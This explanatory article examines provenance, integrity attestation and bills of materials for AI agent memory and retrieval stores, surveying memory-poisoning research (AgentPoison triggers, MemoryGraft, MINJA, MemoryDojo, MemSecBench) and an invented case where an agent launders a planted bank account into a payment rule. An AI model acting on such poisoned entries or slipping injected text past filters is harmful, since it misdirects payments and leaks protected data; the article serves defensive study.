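# Provenance and integrity attestation for AI agent memory and retrieval corpora

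## The stores an agent reads and writes, and the tools for checking them

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser, a file system or a payment service. The model has only what it learned in training and the text in its prompt, so developers attach stores of text to it. A *retrieval corpus* is a collection of documents, usually written by people, such as contracts, manuals and company policies. An *agent memory* holds text that the agent saved in one session and can look up in later ones. The term *knowledge store*, or store for short, covers either or both. An *entry* is one unit that a search of the store can return, either a passage of a document or a single saved memory.

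Anyone who gets a bad entry into a store can steer the agent whenever a later search retrieves that entry, an attack that security researchers call poisoning. Software companies face a related problem because their programs contain a great deal of other people's code, and they have learned to list the pieces, sign them and record how each was made. *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain*, an August 2026 blog post from the Agentic AI Foundation, calls for similar controls on agent memory, arguing that memory is "executable influence". For example, a note telling the agent to always use the production database is only text, but an agent can act on it.

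Provenance and integrity attestation is an attempt to apply the software methods to an agent's text. Provenance is the record of where a text came from, who wrote it and what happened to it afterwards. Integrity means that nobody has altered the text unnoticed. The methods fit imperfectly, mostly because an agent's memory keeps changing, whereas code is fixed between releases.

### How retrieval works

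Documents usually reach the model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) divides RAG into two phases. In the first, before any question arrives, software cuts each document into short passages, or chunks. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. A database stores the vectors alongside their chunks.

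The second phase starts with a question. The same embedding model turns the question into a vector q, and the database returns the k chunks whose vectors c lie nearest to it. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity,

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖),

which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they stand at right angles. The software then pastes the k chunks into the prompt together with the question, and the language model writes its answer from both.

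Kim and colleagues give an example in which the search returns the three nearest chunks (k = 3). A user of a financial system asks by what percentage revenue rose from 2023 to 2024. One chunk gives revenue of $8 million for 2023, another gives $10 million for 2024, and the third says the company is headquartered in Zurich. The model answers 25%. The Zurich chunk doesn't help answer the question, but it is in the prompt because the search returns three chunks whether or not they are all relevant.

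Matching by meaning finds things that a keyword search would miss. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the guide to its commercial search service, gives the example of a user asking when we went to the moon. A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no words with the question but scores 65% for similarity in meaning. A sentence about eating a delicious moon cake shares more words with the question than any other candidate but scores 28%. By default, the service returns at most 10 results and cuts files into chunks of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Neighboring chunks overlap by 400 tokens, so most sentences in a long file appear in two chunks. For a short period after someone removes a file, searches may still return its content.

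This ranking matters for security because it selects entries for the model by closeness of meaning, regardless of who wrote them or whether they are true. Developers can add such information by hand. OpenAI lets them attach up to 16 attributes to a file and restrict a search to files with given values, so a company could search only the files its legal department supplied. But somebody has to record the source first and then remember to filter on it.

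Ordinary testing can also miss a bad entry. Kim and colleagues propose measuring the share of chunks that a set of test questions retrieves at least once. If every test of a 100-chunk corpus retrieves the same three chunks, the system may score very well even though the tests have covered only 3% of the corpus. Those tests would miss a bad entry that is retrieved only for one rare question.

### What changes when the agent writes

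In classic RAG, people maintain the corpus and the system only reads it. *Training a Knowledge Base* (2026) describes this corpus as "an input, never an output". Agent memory is both, because the agent also writes to it. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) makes the same distinction, between static outside sources and a lasting store that the agent fills through its own actions and the feedback it gets. The survey's examples also show that the distinction has blurred, since both kinds of system use vector indexes and semantic search, and some retrieval systems now rewrite their own contents. Who can write to a store therefore matters more for checking it than whether its developer calls it RAG or memory.

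*Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) writes the agent's behavior at step t as

y_t ~ f_θ( φ(o_t, s_t) ⊕ ψ(M_t; q_t) ).

Here f_θ is the language model with weights θ, o_t is what the agent currently observes, s_t is any other state it carries, and M_t is the memory. The term ψ(M_t; q_t) is what a search of the memory with query q_t returns, and ⊕ joins the two parts, often by pasting one text after the other. The output y_t is what the agent writes or does. After acting, the agent may update the memory to M_{t+1}, which it reads from in the next step.

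In the formula, the weights θ never change, so inspecting the model will not reveal a problem in the memory. Two copies of the same model with different memories can act differently on the same request. The formula also describes a loop, because what the agent reads from memory affects what it writes, and some of what it writes goes back into memory.

The memory also changes in normal use. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* describes how one operation forms a new entry from something the agent saw or did, and a second then fits it into the store, where it may merge duplicates, settle conflicts between entries or drop entries of little use. Because memory is meant to change, a checker can't treat a change as a warning sign the way it could in a fixed corpus, and it needs some way to tell a legitimate rewrite from a malicious one.

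Anthropic sells such a memory for its managed agents. Its guide *Using agent memory* explains that each session starts fresh and that a memory store carries information from one session to the next. The store is a folder of text documents that the agent reads and edits with its ordinary file tools, so retrieval need not involve vectors. As of November 2026, a session could use up to eight stores, each with room for 10,000 memories. The agent can read and write to an attached store unless the developer chooses read-only access. In a June 2026 edition of the guide, Anthropic warned that, with this default, an agent handling untrusted input such as web pages could follow an attacker's instructions and write malicious content into the store, which later sessions would read as trusted memory.

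Few systems check a memory entry between writing it and using it. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) coded 435 works on agents with persistent state by the operations each one covers. Retrieval appeared in 269 works and writing in 200, compared with 87 for validation, which would check an entry before the agent relies on it, and 27 for rollback, which repairs decisions that a bad entry caused. They describe their collection as a map with a chosen scope, not a census, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but sampling is unlikely to explain the imbalance. They also note that an entry in an ordinary vector store becomes available for retrieval as soon as the agent writes it.

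### A purchasing agent

In this invented example, a company's agent orders supplies and pays invoices. The agent's retrieval corpus holds 1,000 company documents, and its memory holds 200 entries. Two of those entries, labeled m7 and m9, matter here.

In session 12 an employee asks the agent to compare suppliers. The agent opens an outside vendor's web page and saves a summary of it as m7. Someone has planted a line on that page giving a false new bank account for the vendor's invoices, and the summary includes the account number.

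In session 15 the agent tidies its notes on payments. It reads m7 and a company policy from the corpus to pay approved vendors within 30 days. It then combines them in m9, an instruction to pay this vendor's invoices within 30 days, to the new account. m9 is a *derived entry*, one that a model wrote from other entries or sources.

In session 20, an employee asks the agent to pay an invoice from the vendor, and the agent retrieves m9. The entry gives a payment rule in the agent's own wording, and half of that rule is valid company policy. Nothing in the text shows that any of it came from a web page. *Laundering* is this loss of an untrusted origin when an agent rewrites outside content as its own entry.

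### The cryptographic tools

A **hash function** turns text of any length into a short string of fixed length. NIST, the US standards institute, requires that, for an approved function, it be infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen output, or two different inputs that produce the same output. If the hash of m9 today equals the hash somebody recorded in session 15, the text is identical.

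An intruder who can rewrite m9 may also be able to replace the noted hash. A **message authentication code** mixes a secret key into the calculation, so only someone with the key can produce the right code for a text. According to NIST's *Message Authentication Codes MAC*, sender and receiver must agree on the key beforehand. Since both hold it, an outsider cannot tell which of them produced a given code.

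A **digital signature** uses a pair of keys instead of a shared secret. The signer signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anybody can check the signature with the public key. If only the agent's software holds the private key, a valid signature on m9 shows that the software signed exactly this text.

All three protect single entries. They do not reveal that somebody has deleted m8, or restored an old version of m9 with its old, still valid signature. A **Merkle log** is a list that only allows additions. Software hashes each item, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. This hash, the *log root*, represents the whole list at that moment. An auditor who kept last week's root can check that this week's log still contains everything last week's did, in the same order.

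An **attestation** is a signed statement about an artifact that others can check, such as that a certain program built a certain index from certain files. What it establishes depends on who signs it and when. In Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026), a single agent card (a file describing an agent to other software) carries two kinds of proof, neither of which can replace the other. A signature made at build time shows that a trusted pipeline produced the card from a known code repository. A check at runtime shows that the card matches the program now serving it.

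A **bill of materials** is a machine-readable list of the components of a software system, and an AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. The list alone provides no assurance about those components, but developers can combine it with attestations, as in OpenFab, a coding tool described by TODO Group (2026). OpenFab's bill of materials records both what an artifact contains and how it was made.

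Most of these tools originated with programs that have fixed components. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026) points out that developers can declare, audit and check the signatures of conventional software's finite set of components before it runs, while an agent takes in material at runtime that nobody vetted at deployment. A bill of materials that lists the purchasing agent's 200 memories is out of date as soon as the agent saves another.

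### Four questions

Asking whether an entry is "verified" can combine four separate questions, and m9 provides a different kind of answer to each.

| Question | What can answer it | Answer for m9 in session 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Has the entry changed? | A hash out of the intruder's reach, an authentication code, a signature or a log | Not since session 15 |
| Who wrote it? | A signature or, among those who share the key, an authentication code | The purchasing agent |
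| What did the writer make it from? | A record of sources, kept at the time of writing | m7 and a company policy; m7 came from the vendor's web page |
| Is it true? | A check against the world, such as a phone call to the vendor | No |

Signatures answer only the first two. m9 passes both, and the agent still sends the money to a stranger.

Even the second answer gives less information than it seems to. Anthropic's system makes a version record for every change to a memory. Only redaction can alter that record afterwards, though the system may delete older records after 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, when an agent makes the change, the record names the session but not the user or key that started it. Anthropic writes in a developer kit comment that attribution "answers who made the write, not who is ultimately responsible." For m9, the answer is "the agent", which doesn't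 identify whoever tampered with the web page and supplied the account number. Telling the model about authorship does help somewhat. The Agentic AI Foundation reports tests by Shub Argha of Arcade.dev in which a warning that stored context came from another agent cut one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%, which is still far too high for an agent that pays invoices.

The third question concerns *lineage*, the part of provenance that links a derived entry to the entries and sources behind it. The version record in the May 2026 developer kit has fields for the content, its hash and size, the path, the time, the kind of change and the writer, but none for sources. When Anthropic launched the feature in April, it said in *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* that developers could tell which agent and session a memory came from. They can then look through that session for what the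 agent had read, which narrows the search but does not establish which of the things read in session 15 went into m9. This gap is common. Ding and colleagues list eight fields for a well-governed memory record, including a chain of sources and the authority behind it, and observe that most systems explicitly represent only the content.

Lineage records also differ in reliability. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes links that the surrounding software records as events happen, links that a person or model infers afterwards, and links that the agent declares, and ranks the agent's declarations as the weakest. An attestation can include any of these. If the agent falsely states that it made m9 from the company policy alone, and signs the statement, the signature proves only that the agent made the claim.

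Cryptography cannot settle the fourth question. SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* cites a VentureBeat report that 633 malicious package versions on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, passed provenance verification with the signing service Sigstore on May 19. Lineage does not make an entry true either. According to Wang and colleagues, a derivation link shows that one text came from another, but does not show whether the rewriting was accurate or the source supports the result. For m9, lineage can still help a person decide where to look. Someone who learns that a bank account number came from a web page knows to call the vendor before paying.

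The records also need protection. Wang and colleagues grade them as only logged, tamper-evident (later changes can be detected) or attested. They found no report of signing, attestation or tamper-evidence in the published descriptions of the tracing systems they reviewed. A company relying on such a system has to trust whoever holds the log, even about whether an entry has changed.

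## How one session can corrupt the sessions after it

The false account number in m9 came from a web page that the purchasing agent read. Attackers can also get into a store in other ways, and a check that stops one may not stop another. For example, requiring a signature on every entry stops an intruder who writes directly to the database, but it wouldn't stop m9, because the agent's own software would sign it like any other entry.

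| Way in | What the attacker needs | Who writes the entry | What a check has to look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct writing | Write access to the database | The attacker | Whether the entry has a valid signature |
| Poisoned document | A document that the normal pipeline takes in | The ingestion software or the agent | Who supplied and approved the document |
| Ordinary conversation | A user account and a memory that users share | The agent | Whose session produced the entry |
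| Laundering | Outside text that the agent reads and rewrites | The agent | Which sources the entry came from |

### Writing to the database directly

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) lists a misconfigured database, a stolen backup and SQL injection (slipping database commands into an input field) as ways to get write access. Early researchers often assumed the attacker had this access and studied what the attacker should write.

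Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, designed entries that surface only when a request contains a *trigger*, a short phrase that the attacker picks. They search for a trigger x that solves

minimize L_uni(x) + λ L_cpt(x), subject to L_tar(x) ≤ η_tar and L_coh(x) ≤ η_coh.

The first term, L_uni, falls as requests containing the trigger move away from ordinary requests in the embedding model's vector space. L_cpt falls as those requests move closer to one another, and λ sets the balance between the two. The constraint on L_tar requires the model to take the harmful action once the planted entries are in its prompt, and the constraint on L_coh requires the request to read naturally. Requests with the trigger therefore fall in a region of the vector space where the attacker's entries are their nearest neighbors. Other requests fall outside that region and get normal answers.

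Chen and colleagues tried this on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a medical-records agent. With less than 0.1% of the store poisoned, the agents retrieved planted entries 82% of the time, and the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time. The abstract gives a success rate above 80%, which fits the retrieval figure but not the rate for the whole attack. Performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%. With so few entries poisoned, someone who inspected 100 at random would have at least a 90% chance of finding no poisoned ones.

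The attack is also difficult because the attacker must write to the store and then get the trigger into somebody's request. The original design requires access to the embedding model too, although the triggers also worked on other embedding models. But an attacker can sometimes write to the store without breaking in. As Chen and colleagues point out, if an agent draws on an unverified public source such as Wikipedia, anyone who can edit a page can add an entry.

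### A poisoned document

In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) hid code that poisons an agent's memory in a file that looks like project documentation. They targeted DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o that saves records of successful tasks and imitates them on similar tasks. When the agent read the file, it also ran the code, which built a store of 110 such records. 100 of them described sensible practice, while the other 10 recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation, and carried tags like "validated" and "safe".

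Srivastava and He then put 12 ordinary requests to the store. For each one, the software took the three best matches by keyword and the three best by meaning, and merged the two lists. The searches returned 48 records, and 23 of them (48%) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9% of the store. Merging the lists helped the attack, because a poisoned record needed to rank high in only one of them.

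The 48% is a retrieval rate, and the paper doesn't report how often the agent then took the shortcut. Srivastava and He also wrote the 12 requests and all 110 records, so the poisoned records were never tested alongside records from real work. The attack works only on an agent that runs code it finds in documents. Within those limits, it is easier to mount than AgentPoison because it needs neither a trigger nor access to the database.

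### An ordinary user's conversation

Many agents save each request with the reasoning they used to answer it, and look up similar past requests as examples. If all users share one memory, an agent can use one user's conversation as an example when answering another user.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, exploited this with an attack they call MINJA. In their medical example, the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's records. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a false reason for looking under B. The agent accepts the reason and saves the question to memory with the wrong reasoning. The attacker then asks again with a shorter version of the false reason. The search now returns the earlier poisoned entry as an example, so the agent needs less prompting to repeat the mistake. After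 four or five rounds of shortening, the false reason is gone from the question, and the memory holds a normal question paired with wrong reasoning. When a doctor later asks about A, the search finds that entry as a close match.

Across three kinds of agent and four datasets, 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced the wrong reasoning the attacker wanted in memory. The attack success rate, the share of later victim questions that led to the wrong reasoning, averaged 76.8%, ranging from 57% for attacks that swapped patients to 99% for a shopping agent.

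These figures can depend heavily on how much harmless material the memory already holds. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31% for swapped patients but stayed above 80% for swapped medications and shopping items. They suggest that the patient questions are short and alike, so harmless records crowd out the poisoned ones.

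Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, saw a steeper fall. When the memory already held six legitimate entries, the attack's success rate dropped from 62% to about 7% against GPT-4o-mini and from 53% to zero against a small Llama model. But they tested only one pair of patients and planted only two poisoned queries, compared with 15 per pair in the original patient experiments. Their search also compared spelling instead of meaning. Tests on an empty memory overstate the danger for some tasks, but not for all, as the medication and shopping results show.

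MINJA depends on users sharing a memory. Giving each user a separate one would block the basic attack, although Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could hijack the victim's account. Signatures would not stop MINJA, because the attacker writes through the agent as a legitimate user, and those entries are properly signed. Sharma distinguishes such a user from an intruder who writes to the database without the signing key.

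### The agent's own summaries

An attacker can also leave text for an agent to read and save to its own memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes work on "zombie agents" showing that agents with web search can store instructions from malicious pages and change their behavior when they retrieve them.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, added one malicious instruction to one tool result and measured how far it spread as the agent carried on with ordinary tasks in later sessions. They used five open-source memory systems and 155 sequences of sessions drawn from office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. After each session, the memory system received a record of it without the memories that the agent had looked up, so old entries could not simply be copied forward. A new poisoned entry appeared only if the agent repeated or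 acted on the instruction, or if the memory system worked it into other entries.

The poison spread in all five memory systems. In sequences limited to one kind of work, the agent (running on GPT-5.6-Luna) often retrieved poisoned entries in later sessions. In 18% to 40% of those cases, depending on the memory system, at least one retrieved entry was a descendant of the original poisoned entry. Yang and colleagues raised that range to 37% to 63% by having a language model refine the instruction's wording against each memory system. The attacker achieved their goal at least once after the first session in 15% to 46% of the sequences with the plain wording, and in 30% to 71% with the refined wording.

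A full memory weakened the attack here too. When the agent started with about 48 earlier conversations in memory, one system, Letta, showed no harmful behavior in later sessions. With another, Memora, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of the sequences, though on only 5% of the later tasks.

The memory system's design also matters. In one banking run, a system called Graphiti stored the instruction word for word, but its search returned extracted facts that left the instruction out. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a tradeoff behind such differences: saving and retrieving more makes agents better at long tasks but also creates more opportunities for poisoning.

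### From a stored entry to a harmful act

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, followed malicious content through every stage between saving and harm. Their benchmark has 310 cases from coding and science, daily life and office work. They ran each case once in each of 24 configurations, which combine two agent programs, four memory systems and three language models. In the first session the agent meets the malicious content, and in a later one a user gives it a normal task to which that content is relevant. (A separate branch tests repair.)

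| Stage | What counts as a pass | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Write | The memory system accepts a new or changed entry | 91.1% |
| Persistence | The new or changed entries express the malicious content | 84.2% |
| Recall | A later search returns the core of that content | 76.1% |
| Adoption | The agent's reasoning or actions follow it | 53.7% |
| Full chain | All of the above, and an outside record shows the harm | 50.3% |

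The 91.1% figure counts only how often the agent saved something, so 84.2% is the better measure of how often poisoning succeeded. The largest drop, 22 percentage points, comes between recall and adoption, when the agent has the malicious content in its context but does not act on it. When the agent does act on it, harm nearly always follows.

The early figures are high partly because of how the test works. Chen and colleagues assume that the malicious content has already reached the agent. In 135 of the 310 cases it arrives in conversation with a user, and in the paper's worked example the task includes saving the malicious exception to long-term memory. An attacker who relies on the agent choosing to save a line from a web page would probably do worse. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded every stage after the first and agreed with human graders about 91% of the time. It was also one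 of the three models under test, so it graded its own behavior in a third of the configurations.

Full-chain success also varied widely around the averages, from 34% to 65% across configurations, and no memory system was consistently the safest. Mem0, for example, lowered the rate with all three models in one of the two agent programs, but in the other it raised the rate from 35% to 49% with the model MiniMax-M3. A company therefore can't infer how safe its own agent is from a test of the same memory system in a different agent.

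### When investigators blame the model

In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline of three agents that share a store and produce reports. They uploaded a fake compliance policy, which led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers in reports where data-protection rules forbid them. The store kept no record of where documents came from, so the planted policy had the same standing as the 90 genuine documents. Ahad and colleagues call this trust laundering. In their setup, the origin is lost at upload, before any agent rewrites anything.

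Ahad and colleagues repeated the experiment with 70 such documents on five fairly small open models. For 14 of the most effective documents, they let the agents write their outputs back to the store over 20 sessions. The share of answers free of the forbidden identifiers fell to 19% of its starting level within five sessions and stayed there, while it rose slightly in a control without a planted document. These results depend heavily on how the identifiers are counted. A text search found the forbidden identifier in 19% of answers, while a language model judge found it in 88%. The researchers attribute the gap to answers that paraphrase the identifier.

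The paper's results only partly support two claims in its abstract. One is that four safety classifiers detected nothing at 510 checkpoints. AprielGuard, whose training specifically covered memory poisoning, and Granite Guardian did flag nothing. But Llama Guard 3 flagged 20% of the final reports, and WildGuard flagged 30% of them and 14% of the documents at upload. Ahad and colleagues had also written the documents to get past such filters.

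The abstract's other claim, that the attribution system attributed all 64 documented failures to the model, is true of only one of the three methods that Ahad and colleagues ran on these laboratory cases. Another method attributed 32 failures to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third returned "memory ambiguous" for all 64. This is still a poor record, because a company that retrains its model to fix a failure wrongly attributed to it leaves the document in place, and the problem returns.

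However, the agent's written reasoning cited the planted document as its authority in 59 of 65 cases. Anyone reading that reasoning would have found the document, but would also have needed to know that it was not real company policy, and the store had no record of who had supplied it. Ahad and colleagues had more success when, instead of reading logs, they removed entries one at a time and reran the pipeline until the harm stopped. This method found the planted document in 21 of the 24 cases in which they could reproduce the harm, and wrongly flagged no documents in 14 clean cases.

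They also tried labeling uploads as external and keeping that label in the store. They acknowledge that an agent's summary of such a document would enter the store labeled as internal, which is how m9 lost the record of its origin.

### Cases in deployed products

There is less evidence from products in use. Ahad and colleagues recount three cases, including EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let injected text past the product's filters and had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. EchoLeak worked within a single session, so it doesn't demonstrate a lasting effect. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, confirmed in October 2025 that injected instructions could persist in agents on Amazon's Bedrock platform.

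In the third case, Microsoft's Defender security team reported in February 2026 that it had found 31 companies in 14 industries poisoning the memory of AI assistants over 60 days. Ahad and colleagues later describe the same 31 as organizations stuck in a cycle of useless retraining, which would make them victims. The title of Microsoft's report, *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, fits Microsoft's account and suggests that the culprits were businesses seeking favorable recommendations, not thieves. MITRE, a US research organization that catalogs attacks on AI systems, now lists memory poisoning as a separate technique.

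Torres, Shrestha and Misra also cite recent incidents with Meta's customer support agents, but as examples of agents misled by false information rather than of memory poisoning. None of these accounts includes a count of harmful actions. They show that people outside laboratories try to poison agent memory, but not how often those attempts succeed.

### From the web page to m9

The attacker in the purchasing example never accesses the company's systems. In session 12, the planted line reaches the agent inside a tool result, among genuine details about the vendor. The software still has the page's address at that point because it has just fetched the page. The agent's summary, m7, restates the attacker's claim in different words. Unless the software saves the page's address with m7, the only trace of the claim's origin is in the log of session 12.

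In session 15, the agent merges m7 with the company's payment policy to produce m9, an order that the attacker never wrote. Only the account number remains from the attacker's text, so m9 contains very little that a filter for malicious instructions could detect.

Because m9 reads like a payment rule, it probably matches the employee's request in session 20 better than m7 does. The agent could still refuse to act on what it retrieves, as happened in a good share of the MemSecBench cases, but nothing in m9 suggests that it should. Even if someone had deleted m7 after session 15, the account number would still have been in m9.

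## Listing knowledge stores in a bill of materials

A company can't check its agent's stores until it knows which ones the agent reads and who can write to them. Software companies keep this kind of information about their programs in a software bill of materials, or SBOM, and governments and standards bodies have begun to extend the SBOM to AI systems. The extended versions cover most of what a company would want to record about a retrieval corpus, but very little about an agent's memory.

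### What a software bill of materials is for

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components, the components inside those components, and so on. It is most useful when someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, because a company can search its SBOMs to quickly find which of its products contain it. The company still has to check whether the flaw is exploitable in those products. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 95% of the known flaws in listed components are not exploitable in the finished product.

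The search also depends on a complete list. According to CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, an SBOM's recipient should be able to conclude that a new flaw doesn't affect them if the flawed component isn't listed. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published this baseline with 17 other American and foreign agencies on July 29, 2026, replacing a 2021 version. The title of TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* suggests that CISA leaves it to others to check that a list is complete.

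The new baseline has 17 data fields, up from seven. Nine describe the SBOM, including its author, the author's signature and the time of the last change. The other eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, license, relationship to other components, hash, and hash algorithm. If information is missing, the author should state whether it is unknown or withheld. The baseline is not legally binding, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to produce an SBOM.

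These rules suit code better than text. CISA defines a component's hash as the hash of an executable file and lets SBOM authors leave out files that aren't code, so an SBOM could omit both of the purchasing agent's stores. Authors may include files that matter for security, such as configuration files, and a memory that influences where the company sends money arguably qualifies. But CISA also asks for a new SBOM with every version or update, and the agent may change its memory in any session.

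The usual search for known flaws doesn't work for memory either. It relies on many companies using the same component, so that one public warning serves all of them. The false payment instruction m9 exists only in one company's memory, so no public database of flaws will list it. An inventory of stores would still help in other ways. If the vendor reports that someone tampered with its web page, the inventory would show the company which of its agents read web pages, which memories those agents write to, and which other agents read those memories. A public corpus that many companies copy, such as a published snapshot of Wikipedia, is closer to an ordinary component, because a warning about one snapshot would help everyone who uses it.

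### The G7's elements for AI systems

CISA's baseline adds no fields for AI and refers readers to separate guidance, *SBOM for AI – Minimum Elements*, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published on May 12, 2026. The cybersecurity agencies of the seven countries wrote it with the European Commission. It has 50 elements in seven clusters, which supplement the ordinary SBOM fields.

| Cluster | Elements | What it describes |
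|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The SBOM itself: author, signature, date, tool |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole system: components, data flows, intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model: identity, hash, training, limitations, license |
| Datasets properties | 10 | Each dataset: identity, hash, origin, sensitivity, license |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software and hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Controls, certifications, security policy, known flaws |
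| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating measures such as uptime |

The elements are voluntary. The working group writes that they create no requirements, standards or legislation, although some countries may already require parts of the same information by law. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, expects revisions as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

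A retrieval corpus fits the system cluster fairly well. The working group lists databases among the components of an AI system, so a vector database counts as a component. Another element describes data flows from source to destination, including two-way exchanges with outside services. The group's example of such an exchange is web grounding, which lets a model consult web pages. The purchasing agent's SBOM could therefore show that web pages reach the agent, so a reviewer would know that outsiders can supply some of its text.

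The dataset cluster is a less certain fit. The group's examples of dataset uses include "context extension", which could describe adding passages from a corpus to a model's prompt. But the phrase appears in a list of uses "with regards to AI model training", and in machine learning it usually means training a model to handle longer prompts. The cluster as a whole covers datasets used during the model's life cycle, so a company can reasonably describe its corpus there, though the group may not have had retrieval in mind.

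The guidance has no separate element for agent memory. The word "memory" appears there only in "Long Short-Term Memory", the name of a neural network design. A company could still list an agent's memory as a database and try to fill in the ten dataset elements for it.

| Dataset element | Corpus of 1,000 documents | Memory of 200 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Easy to give | Easy to give |
| Description | Documents for retrieval | Notes for later sessions, a use the guidance doesn't mention |
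| Content | Contracts, manuals and policies | Whatever the agent chose to save |
| Identifier | The address of one release | The address of a store whose contents change |
| Hash | Valid until the next release | Valid until the next write |
| Provenance | The departments that supplied the documents | The agent, and everything it read in every session |
| Statistical properties | Number and length of documents | The same, until the next write |
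| Sensitivity | Known from the documents | Unknown in advance, since users may type anything |
| Dependency relationship | The software that prepares the documents | The agent's software, and the corpus behind some entries |
| License | Usually clear | Unclear for notes that quote other people's pages |

The hash is the clearest mismatch. The working group's example is "the hash over the dataset file". A corpus of 1,000 documents needs a small workaround, in which software hashes each document, writes the hashes into one file, and hashes that file. Anyone who holds the documents can repeat the calculation. The same procedure works on the memory, but the hash stops matching as soon as the agent saves entry 201.

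Provenance and dependency are also too coarse. The dependency element can record that one dataset derives largely from another, so the company could note that the memory draws on the corpus. But the element connects whole datasets, not individual entries, so the company could not record that m9 combines a payment policy from the corpus with an account number from a web page.

The working group also considered an element for an AI system's autonomy, meaning how much it can decide and do by itself. It acknowledged that this information could help people judge how much damage a compromise might do, but left the element out, partly because different countries may handle autonomy through other rules, such as safety requirements. The omission is serious for a poisoned store because m9 leads directly to a loss if the agent can pay by itself, but only to a suspicious request that someone may catch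 if a person must approve each payment. The SBOM's reader can't tell which case applies unless the author records it elsewhere, for example under security controls.

### How CycloneDX and SPDX describe data

The CISA and G7 documents set out what to record. Two formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, determine how most authors write it down.

CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. The standards body Ecma International published the current version, 1.7, in December 2025 as *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification*. CycloneDX can list data as a component in its own right, with a description, a sensitivity classification and the names of those who own and look after it. A bill of materials can include any other information as "properties", which are name-value pairs. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* presents these as a way to include data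 that the standard doesn't officially support.

SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, has a set of 18 fields for datasets, six of them required. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 90 contributors developed these fields together with a set for AI models. The dataset fields cover such things as how people collected and cleaned the data, what it is for, how noisy it is and whether it contains sensitive personal information. One field describes how the dataset gets updated. For a memory, an author could write there that the agent adds entries during its sessions. This is the closest either format comes to recording that a store keeps changing, but a checker can't verify the description.

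Other SPDX rules show that the specification was designed with published datasets in mind. SPDX's *Dataset* requires every dataset to have exactly one declared license and exactly one concluded license, which is the license that the SBOM's author believes applies. This requirement makes sense for a dataset downloaded from the internet, but it is odd for notes that an agent writes for itself.

Neither format has a component type for agent memory, and the next versions may only partly change this. OWASP planned CycloneDX 2.0 for fall 2026, with Ecma approval expected in December. According to OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon*, a record will be able to list what an agent may do, which tools it may call and where a human must approve, alongside its observed behavior. That would supply the information about autonomy that the G7 group left out. Each conclusion in a record will also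 include its evidence, its date and who reached it, so a supplier and an outside auditor can record different conclusions in the same document.

The first release candidate of SPDX 3.1 came out on January 26, 2026, and SPDX's *News & Announcements* listed no final version by mid-October. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes new sets of fields for cloud services and operations, and updated ones for AI and datasets. Security use cases for agents were still on the roadmap for the second release candidate. Rajbahadur and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners before SPDX 3.0 came out. The only fields the practitioners requested that the format couldn't represent concerned configuration and deployment, and the working group postponed those to version 3.1.

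### Proposals for agents

Of the bills of materials proposed specifically for agents, Chu's comes closest to listing memory contents. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) argues that ordinary SBOMs miss things that shape an agent's behavior but aren't part of any software package, such as its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and its starting memory. Chu's Agent Bill of Materials therefore requires a hash of the system prompt and makes a hash of the "initial memory state" optional. Chu finds no CycloneDX equivalent for either. Chu calls the proposal a conceptual specification. It includes a data format and a program that checks records against it, but no tool that generates the records.

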